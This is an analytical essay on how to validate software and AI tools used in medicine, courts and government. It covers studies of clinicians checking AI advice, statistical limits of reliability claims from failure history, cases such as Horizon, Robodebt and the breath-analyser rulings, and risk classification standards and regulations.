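The FDA's examples of exempt software assume a professional who is "expected to have sufficient time and training". Many doctors don't have the time or inclination to read a clinical study between patients. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a doctor can read about 480 words in two minutes, but a 4,000-word study report would take about 17. A doctor who gets ten full reports will therefore hardly ever review them, even though it is possible in principle.

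Short explanations are more realistic, but people may not spend much time on those either. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the stage of a pregnancy from scans with the help of an AI system. They averaged 17.2 seconds per image before the researchers added explanations and 19.6 seconds afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

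The difficulty of checking an output matters as well as the time it takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an automated answer when it is harder to check independently. A rule that relies on users to review the output is therefore least reliable for the tools that most need reviewing.

A maker could test whether users can check the output by planting 20 known errors among 200 outputs, giving doctors two minutes per output, and counting how many errors they catch. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that they meet the fourth criterion, but sets no pass mark. Asking doctors whether they like the explanations would be a poor substitute. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with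 whether they followed the AI's advice on treating sepsis.

### Experiments on catching errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people use a model better when they can see inside it. In total, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

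In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model with its weights hidden.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices had the same result.

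The model's weights probably distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. People also corrected errors better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. A hospital could easily copy both changes. For example, the dose spreadsheet could highlight a body weight that is unusual for the child's age, or ask the nurse for a rough dose before showing its own.

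Doctors miss errors too, though they may behave differently when treating patients than members of the public do when pricing apartments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, every radiologist could check the suggestions against the mammograms.

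Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *An Exploratory Study* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became significantly less accurate when they used AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

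### Trials with language models

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a coloured map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (2026). In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

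Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who got only a diagnosis. Those who got the list were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors spotting flawed reasoning more easily, but their figures for wrong advice support this only in part. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when they saw the reasoning behind it. When they saw only the diagnosis and a few accompanying words, they adopted it in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether those words were correct. Seeing the reasoning therefore didn't help them reject errors more often.

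Part of the gain may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, but that excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

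Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list, adopting the first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The errors were in different cases for each format, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives some reason to doubt the FDA's 2022 view that people question a list more than a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

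Results from other trials are less worrying, though they don't show much careful review either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, and neither the scores nor the time per case differed significantly. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently ignored a lot of good advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against blind copying, but doctors who barely read the assessments would have produced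 the same result.

User review can also become less useful as models get more accurate. When given step-by-step reasoning, Spitzer's radiologists rejected about 9% of correct diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones. At those rates, over 1,000 cases with a model that is right 80% of the time, they would reject about 74 correct diagnoses and 139 wrong ones, so their review would probably help. With a model that is right 98% of the time, they would reject 90 correct diagnoses and only 14 wrong ones. Doctors might learn to trust the better model more, but then they would catch fewer of its errors. An exemption that relies on the user's judgment therefore gets harder to defend as the tool becomes better than the user.

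### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. She points out that an added explanation can't match the black box in every case, because it would then be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

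Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. She and her colleagues produced a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. If such a list does as well as a secret score, courts gain no accuracy by using the secret score. The argument is much weaker for a record summariser, because nobody has a readable model that does the same job.

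In the apartment experiments, people who could read the model were worse at catching its biggest mistake, which is an obvious objection to Rudin. But they were reading it while trying to price apartments. A validator with more time could look at the same weights, see that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, and check what it predicts for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The developers could then fix the model before anyone used it. Readable models are preferable because they make validation easier and more thorough, but they still need validation, and the checking shouldn't be left to users.

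## Judging a tool by familiarity and failure history

Few people check a thermometer before relying on its reading, and few police officers check the arithmetic in a breath-alcohol analyser. They trust these tools because they have been around for a long time. Rule-makers sometimes reason the same way, as the European Commission did when it treated long use as a sign of basic data processing.

A tool's long history can mean only that people are used to it. That history is evidence of reliability if people have seen the tool work and somebody would have noticed when it failed. Suppose a ward has used a spreadsheet to calculate phenytoin doses for five years without a complaint. Those five years are good evidence if a pharmacist recalculated every dose. Without such checks, staff may have mistaken the symptoms of an overdose for those of the patient's illness.

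Familiarity can even weaken the evidence, because people who trust a tool check it less often and find fewer of its errors.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a tool fails at random, r times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. If a tool has run for 3/r hours without failing, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r, because a tool with a higher rate would run that long without failing less than one time in 20. The same formula works for a tool that people use occasionally, with uses in place of hours.

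Showing that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about three times that many uses, or 30,000, without a failure. A police force that gives 100 breath tests a day could do that in ten months if it had a way of noticing wrong results. If one of the 30,000 tests fails, the claim requires about 4.7 times as many uses instead of three, so the force can claim only that the analyser fails less than once in about 6,300 tests.

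The most commonly quoted limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Showing that a system's failure rate is below this limit takes three billion hours of operation, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini don't think the limit is unreasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

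Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

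Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The observer could expect a million hours without failure after such a short test only if they more or less believed that before the test began.

Years of repairs don't solve the problem either. The most common faults tend to appear first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the program had to run almost 12 times as long for the average time between failures to rise 3.6-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. Because a repair can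 introduce a new fault, a cautious engineer restarts the count of failure-free running time after each one.

Britain's nuclear inspectors responded by limiting how reliable an operator could claim its software was. Under a 1991 draft guide, an operator could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508, the standard that sorts hardware into Type A and Type B, lets a manufacturer rely on past operation instead of showing that it followed the standard's development process. The standard calls such a device "proven in use". The device must have a limited and clearly specified function, and its record has to meet three main conditions:

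- The record comes from the same version of the device, including its software.
- The past conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough. This covers anything that might trigger a hidden fault, such as the surroundings, the functions in use, the connected systems and the people operating the device.
- The manufacturer had an effective way to detect and record failures.

A long record can still fail the first condition. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a huge outage on 15 January 1990, a few weeks after AT&T updated the switches' software. The phenytoin spreadsheet would fail the second condition if a hospital copied it from a ward that weighs children in kilograms to one that weighs them in pounds.

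The standard's four safety levels limit how often continuously operating equipment may fail dangerously. Applying the 3/r formula to each limit gives the clean record that a device would need:

| Safety level | Limit on dangerous failures | Clean record needed | Time with one device | Time with 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 13 days |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 340 years | 4 months |
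| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34,000 years | 34 years |

A popular sensor could therefore build up a useful record quickly, at least for the lower levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, even though another part of the standard says such tests can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

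These figures assume that every failure reaches the manufacturer. Many customers will throw away a cheap, faulty sensor and buy another. If the manufacturer hears about only one failure in ten, it needs ten times as many hours to support the same claim. Three million hours without a complaint would then support level 1, not level 2. The manufacturer also has to know how long its devices were running, because time in a warehouse doesn't count.

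### Good records that did not transfer

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the 16 bits set aside for it could hold. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because that rocket's flight path never produced a number that large.

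The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Some of its software came from an older machine, the Therac-20, which had no such history. Investigators later found one of the same faults in the Therac-20, but separate safety circuits had stopped the beam whenever the software went wrong. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25. No one had counted the older software's failures, and the Therac-20's good record depended on the circuits as well as the software.

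### Breath-alcohol analysers

A breath-alcohol analyser's record in the field is poor evidence of its accuracy, even though police have used analysers since the 1950s and courts have routinely accepted the results for most of that time. Neither the driver nor the officer knows the driver's true alcohol level, so neither can tell if the analyser reads 0.09% when the true level is 0.07%.

In *State v. Chun*, New Jersey's supreme court had outside experts review the source code of one breath tester, the Alcotest 7110. The defence's experts reported that an automatic checking tool had raised about three warnings for every five lines, though such tools also flag harmless matters of style. They also found that the program averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on. After four readings, the last counts for half of the result and the first for an eighth.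 Readings of 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.09 average 0.075, but this method gives 0.08, which is the legal limit. Readings from a steady breath should be much closer together, so the effect would normally be small.

In March 2008 the court held that the analyser was generally reliable, provided the state made some changes. The most important programming error could produce a wrong final result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction and set out how to recalculate the affected results by hand. People found this error by reading the code, after ordinary use had failed to reveal it.

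A sound program wasn't enough either. In 2018 the same court ruled out the results of more than 20,000 New Jersey breath tests because a police sergeant calibrating the analysers had skipped the required check of the test liquid's temperature with a certified thermometer.

Massachusetts had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2015, its highest court ruled that defendants could test the reliability of the Alcotest 7110 breath tester, including its source code. Drivers from across the state then challenged its successor, the Alcotest 9510. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Decision casts doubt on 'thousands' of OUI cases* (2017) reports that, in the first ruling on that challenge, the judge accepted results from devices the state had calibrated since mid-September 2014, but not the earlier ones.

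State investigators then found that the Office of Alcohol Testing, which calibrated the devices, hid inaccuracies and claimed a much lower failure rate than the true one, according to Criminal Legal News' *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Casts Nearly 30,000 DUI Convictions in Doubt*. With narrow exceptions, the judge excluded nearly eight years of results, from 1 June 2011 to 18 April 2019, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *SJC takes up lingering questions on 'unreliable' breath tests*.

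Lindsey Hallinan's case settled what this meant for people already convicted. In 2013 an Alcotest 9510 at a police checkpoint gave her a reading of 0.23%, almost three times the limit. She believed it was wrong but saw no way to fight it, so she admitted to the facts. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court held that defendants in her position are entitled to a conclusive presumption of "egregious government misconduct". The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) explained that to have a conviction overturned, each defendant must also show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct.

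Hallinan's admission also shows how a tool's record can overstate its reliability. When a driver pleads guilty because challenging the reading seems hopeless, nobody examines it, and the case looks like another success for the analyser. A large number of convictions is therefore weak evidence that the readings were right.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. If a police force took a blood sample alongside each of 300 randomly chosen breath tests and found no serious disagreement, it could claim that fewer than 1% of its breath tests are seriously wrong. Even 300,000 breath tests would not support that claim if nobody had compared them with anything.

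### The English presumption that computers work

English courts have long presumed that "mechanical instruments were in order" at the relevant time, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, calls this wording the classic statement of the presumption. The old cases involved instruments such as speedometers and traffic lights. Other people constantly used the same traffic lights, so a broken set would soon have caused complaints.

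Criminal courts used to treat computer evidence more strictly. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a computer document as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

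Section 69 could be a nuisance. In one drink-driving case, the clock in a breath analyser was more than an hour wrong. The fault did not affect the alcohol reading, but the argument over whether section 69 excluded the printout went to the House of Lords, which ruled the printout admissible. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, also disliked the rule. In 1995 it told the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, that having to prove its computers were working was "somewhat onerous", as Computer Weekly revealed in 2021.

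In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It relied partly on a law professor's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from data entered incorrectly. If that were true, a computer that nobody had complained about would have no serious faults, and the presumption would be reasonable. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied the old presumption about instruments to computers.

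### Horizon

The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches across the UK. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when it wasn't, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette.

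In theory a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption. The Ministry of Justice explains that once a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But Fujitsu recorded Horizon's failure history in a log of known errors, which had thousands of entries, and a subpostmaster facing trial had no access to it.

Horizon handled the vast majority of transactions correctly, but that proved very little about any one shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each make 1,000 transactions a day, and the software gets one in a million wrong. Even that low rate produces ten errors a day, or 3,650 a year. Prosecutors choose branches where the accounts don't balance, and the errors are concentrated in those branches. To judge a particular shortfall, a court would need to know how often software faults cause shortfalls compared with how often subpostmasters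 steal, which can't be worked out from Horizon's overall accuracy.

The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it mainly blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Many subpostmasters had also pleaded guilty, as Hallinan did. But if prosecutors had been required to prove that Horizon worked, they would have found it much harder to keep quiet about its faults. Parliament overturned hundreds of the remaining convictions in 2024.

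Capture, Horizon's predecessor, which some branches ran from floppy disks, has led to a smaller group of disputed convictions. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it. A prosecutor with no records of a program can truthfully say it knows of no failures, even if the program did fail.

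### Separating records from software output

In January 2025 the government asked whether the presumption was still suitable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) points out that section 69, if simply brought back, could now cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. Prosecutors might then have to prove that a phone was working before showing a jury a threat sent from it.

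The ministry therefore suggested a line between evidence that software generates and evidence that a device "merely" captures or records:

| Reform would cover | Reform would not cover |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Software that detects fraud or plagiarism | Digital photographs and video |
| Automatic reports based on entries in a device, such as a hospital's handheld computers | Breathalyser readouts |
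| AI and algorithms | Reports of data extracted from mobile phones |

Judging a tool by familiarity and failure history works well for text messages. The dispute is usually about who wrote the message and what it meant, and the owner of a phone that garbled messages would notice within hours. The method works badly for breathalysers, which calculate an alcohol level from the light that a breath sample absorbs or the current that the alcohol produces. Massachusetts had to throw out nearly eight years of breathalyser results.

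The ministry didn't explain why it left breathalysers out, though it mentioned the high volume of driving prosecutions and the need to keep the courts working. These are good reasons to avoid the cost of a hearing on every breath test, but they don't show that breathalysers are reliable. Requiring disclosure of each device's calibration history would cost much less than a hearing.

### What became of the reform

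In February 2026, during House of Lords debates on the Victims and Courts Bill, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew that amendment and proposed a more flexible one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

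The second version handles text messages better than section 69 or the ministry's list, because it requires no work until somebody objects. It also doesn't need a definition of software output. But it relies on defendants to object, and a subpostmaster who doesn't know that Horizon has faults may blame herself. Baroness Kidron raised a related problem when she asked how anyone could contest a result without access to the system that produced it.

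The Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear". Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter of the subpostmasters, used a letter from the minister to list countries that already require more, and said their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of a system before a court relies on its output, and India has a strict statutory authentication procedure.

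But Arbuthnot had also met the minister, Baroness Levitt, and got the impression that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026 without it.

Two days later the committee that writes those rules had a narrow item on computer evidence on its agenda. Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". The committee's 29 June amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore survived both the Act and the new rules. The ministry still says it will publish a summary of the responses to its 2025 questions "in due course". Beamish thinks the government has classed the subject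 as "too hard to deal with".

### A record for a model that changes every few months

Language models make the presumption harder to defend, because a model can be working properly and still be wrong. A record summariser that invents a diagnosis has not broken down, since it produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. Evidence that the computer was in order at the time would therefore be irrelevant, and a court would need to know how often that version of the model invents things.

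A hospital that uses a model to produce 500 summaries a day will have about 90,000 in six months. A summary counts as evidence only if somebody compares it with the full record, because a doctor who reads only the summary won't notice what it left out. If all 90,000 were checked and had no serious errors, the 3/r formula would support an error rate below one in 30,000. If clinicians check 50 a month and find no serious errors, they will have 300 clean cases after six months, enough to support an error rate below 1%, but by then the supplier may be about to replace the model.

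A strict reading of "proven in use" would restart the count with each new version. If a supplier's earlier models were all good, the next one probably will be too, but not with enough certainty to leave it unchecked. Littlewood and Strigini analysed this kind of inference for software development methods in general. If n products out of n have succeeded, and nobody has any other information, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good models, that leaves a one in ten chance of a bad one, which is too high for a tool that nobody intends to check. They also warn that the calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is like the old ones and engineers have no convincing way to measure how alike two programs are. Even two models from the same supplier whose names differ by one digit may differ in size, training data and behaviour.

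A hospital could instead ask its supplier to keep the old version running. This preserves the model's track record, but also its known weaknesses. The conditions of use will change anyway, as doctors give the model longer patient records or use it for patients nobody had in mind at the start.

The hospital's test cases stay useful for longer than its count of clean uses. It can save every record that an earlier version summarised badly, add a few thousand ordinary ones, and run each new version on all of them before any doctor sees it. An automatic detector of omissions costs 3 to 13 cents a summary, so checking 3,000 summaries would cost between $90 and $390, plus the clinicians' time to review the flagged ones. If the new version made no serious errors on 3,000 representative records, and the detector and clinicians could be trusted to catch them, the hospital could claim an error rate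 below one in 1,000 on the first day. It would need to count the old failures separately, because records chosen for their difficulty aren't a random sample.

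## Matching scrutiny to the harm an error can do

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. A record summariser that misspells a doctor's name once in 1,000 summaries needs less attention than one that omits a serious allergy once in 10,000. Many rules therefore base the amount of scrutiny on the harm a tool's errors could cause, regardless of how the tool works. Two government tools, one that divided by 26 and one that copied rows between files, show how much harm simple software can do.

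### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it thought people should not have received. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly gave yearly totals. When the welfare agency had no better data, it spread the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

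Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so every payment is correct.

Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit should have been reduced by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $450 a fortnight. The scheme therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

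Averaging works for people who earn about the same all year. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging was therefore least reliable for the kind of people who often need benefits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that income averaging, as the government used it, neither gave accurate results nor followed the legal rules for calculating income. In her preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's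 banking regulator.

Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Most of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

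Staff needed to compare some of the debts with people's payslips to find the problem. Testing the arithmetic would not have revealed it, because the computer divided correctly. Checking 300 cases at $500 each would have cost $150,000, less than 0.01 per cent of the debts the scheme later raised.

### England's lost Covid cases

In September 2020 England's health authorities were using Excel files to pass positive Covid tests to contact tracers. The old file format holds only 65,536 rows, and each test took up several. When a file was full, the remaining cases were left out. Nearly 16,000 cases went missing between 25 September and 2 October, and nobody noticed until 3 October. The patients still got their results, but the tracers were late in warning the people those patients had met.

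More or less by chance, many more cases reached contact tracers late in some areas than in others. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared subsequent infections and deaths in areas with many late cases and areas with few, and estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths.

*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed the people involved instead of comparing areas. It matched 15,285 of the delayed cases to tracing records and compared them with 43,742 cases from the same days that arrived on time. Tracing took a median of six days after the test in the delayed group and three in the other. Two steps along each chain of infection, 7.9% of contacts outside the household caught Covid in the delayed group, compared with 5.9%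 in the other. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

Only ten of the roughly 40,000 contacts in the delayed group died within 28 days of a positive test. If the error caused 1,500 deaths, nearly all must have been among unreported contacts or people infected further along the chain. That is possible, because infections multiply and many contacts go unreported. But cases were already rising faster in some regions than in others, which could have inflated the estimate from comparing areas. Findlater and colleagues also point out that Fetzer and Graeber identified the affected cases by test dates that only partly matched the real ones. The true toll was probably well below 1,500, though Findlater's study was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths.

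The authorities could have prevented most of the delay by comparing the number of cases sent each day with the number received.

### Safety classes for medical software

IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, sorts programs by the worst injury they could contribute to. The version amended in 2015 has three classes:

| Class | What a software failure could lead to |
|---|---|
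| A | No injury, or no unacceptable risk of one after counting safeguards outside the software |
| B | An unacceptable risk of an injury that isn't serious |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

Developers in every class have to write down what the software should do and test the finished system. Class B adds work such as documenting how the parts fit together and checking each part separately. Class C also requires a detailed design. Until developers have classified a program, they must treat it as class C.

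A hospital could classify its phenytoin spreadsheet in four steps:

1. *Could a failure put a patient in danger?* Yes, because a wrong number on the screen can become a wrong dose.
2. *How likely is a failure?* The standard tells developers to assume that the software will fail. The spreadsheet gets no credit for its short formula or its five years without a complaint.
3. *Do any safeguards outside the software make the risk acceptable?* Suppose the ward has only a limiter that blocks doses above 1,500 milligrams. It would let through 792 milligrams for a child who needs 360, so the answer is no.
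4. *How serious could the injury be?* Too much phenytoin in a vein can stop the heart, so the spreadsheet is in class C.

The answer to step 3 might change if a pharmacist worked out every dose independently, and the spreadsheet could then move to class B or even class A. But the pharmacist would have to check the child's actual weight, because copying "44" from the screen into a second calculation would give 792 milligrams again.

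Class C is sensible for a spreadsheet whose errors could kill a child, and a rule that exempted simple arithmetic would have excluded it. However, the standard covers how developers build and maintain software, and leaves final validation of the device to other standards.

### Counting the chance of catching the error

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, applies a similar idea to the tools that engineers use to develop a car's electronics. Engineers first decide whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error into the car or fail to detect one. If it could, they rate their confidence that they would prevent or catch the error. The two answers give a tool confidence level:

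| Could the tool cause or miss a safety error? | High confidence of catching it | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Yes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Level 1 tools need no further evidence that they are suitable. At the higher levels, the evidence can come from past use, a review of how the maker developed the tool, development under a safety standard, or validation. For level 3 tools used on the most safety-critical functions, the standard recommends the last two over the others.

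A compiler, for example, turns an engineer's code into instructions for a chip, and a fault in it could make the brakes fail. Engineers who thoroughly test the compiled program on the real chip can put the compiler at level 1, while a team that tests very little would have to put the same compiler at level 3.

On this scale, the Excel files that lost England's Covid cases would have been at level 3, because an error could do harm and nobody was looking for one. Counting the cases each day would have made the error much easier to catch. Adding such a check often takes less work than validating the tool.

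A high rating for detection also needs evidence, such as a test with planted errors, especially if the check depends on a person.

### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments have to fill in a questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Maximum points |
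|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Higher levels require more peer review and more human involvement. Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that gets at least 80% of the points for these questions can take 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points would then fall from 53% to 45% of the maximum, and from Level III to Level II.

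Adding up points can hide a severe harm among many harmless features. A system with the worst answers on impact gets 52 points, or 31% of the total. Without points from other areas, it would be at Level II, which the government describes as moderate impact. In practice, a harmful system would usually get points elsewhere too, since it probably uses personal data. IEC 62304 avoids this problem by classifying software by its worst outcome.

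The instructions for uncertain answers are harder to defend. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Government of Canada tells it to select the option with the lowest score. A department that never investigated how its system might hurt people could get a lower level than one that did. IEC 62304 instead requires developers who don't know to assume the worst case.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work show a score of 30, which put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review or public notice. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the process relies on self-assessment, so the department that wants the system also answers the questions. The department must publish its answers, though, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

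### Exempting minor tasks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including jobs, education, policing, credit and public benefits. Some tools in these areas do little more than tidy files, so Article 6(3) releases a system from the high-risk rules if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
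- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The reasoning is that such systems don't materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the conditions narrowly. Their examples suggest where the line runs:

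| Could be released | Remains high-risk |
|---|---|
| Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Showing a benefits officer the relevant law | Recommending a result for a particular claim |
| Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |

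A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into small procedural parts, because the European Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a system either.

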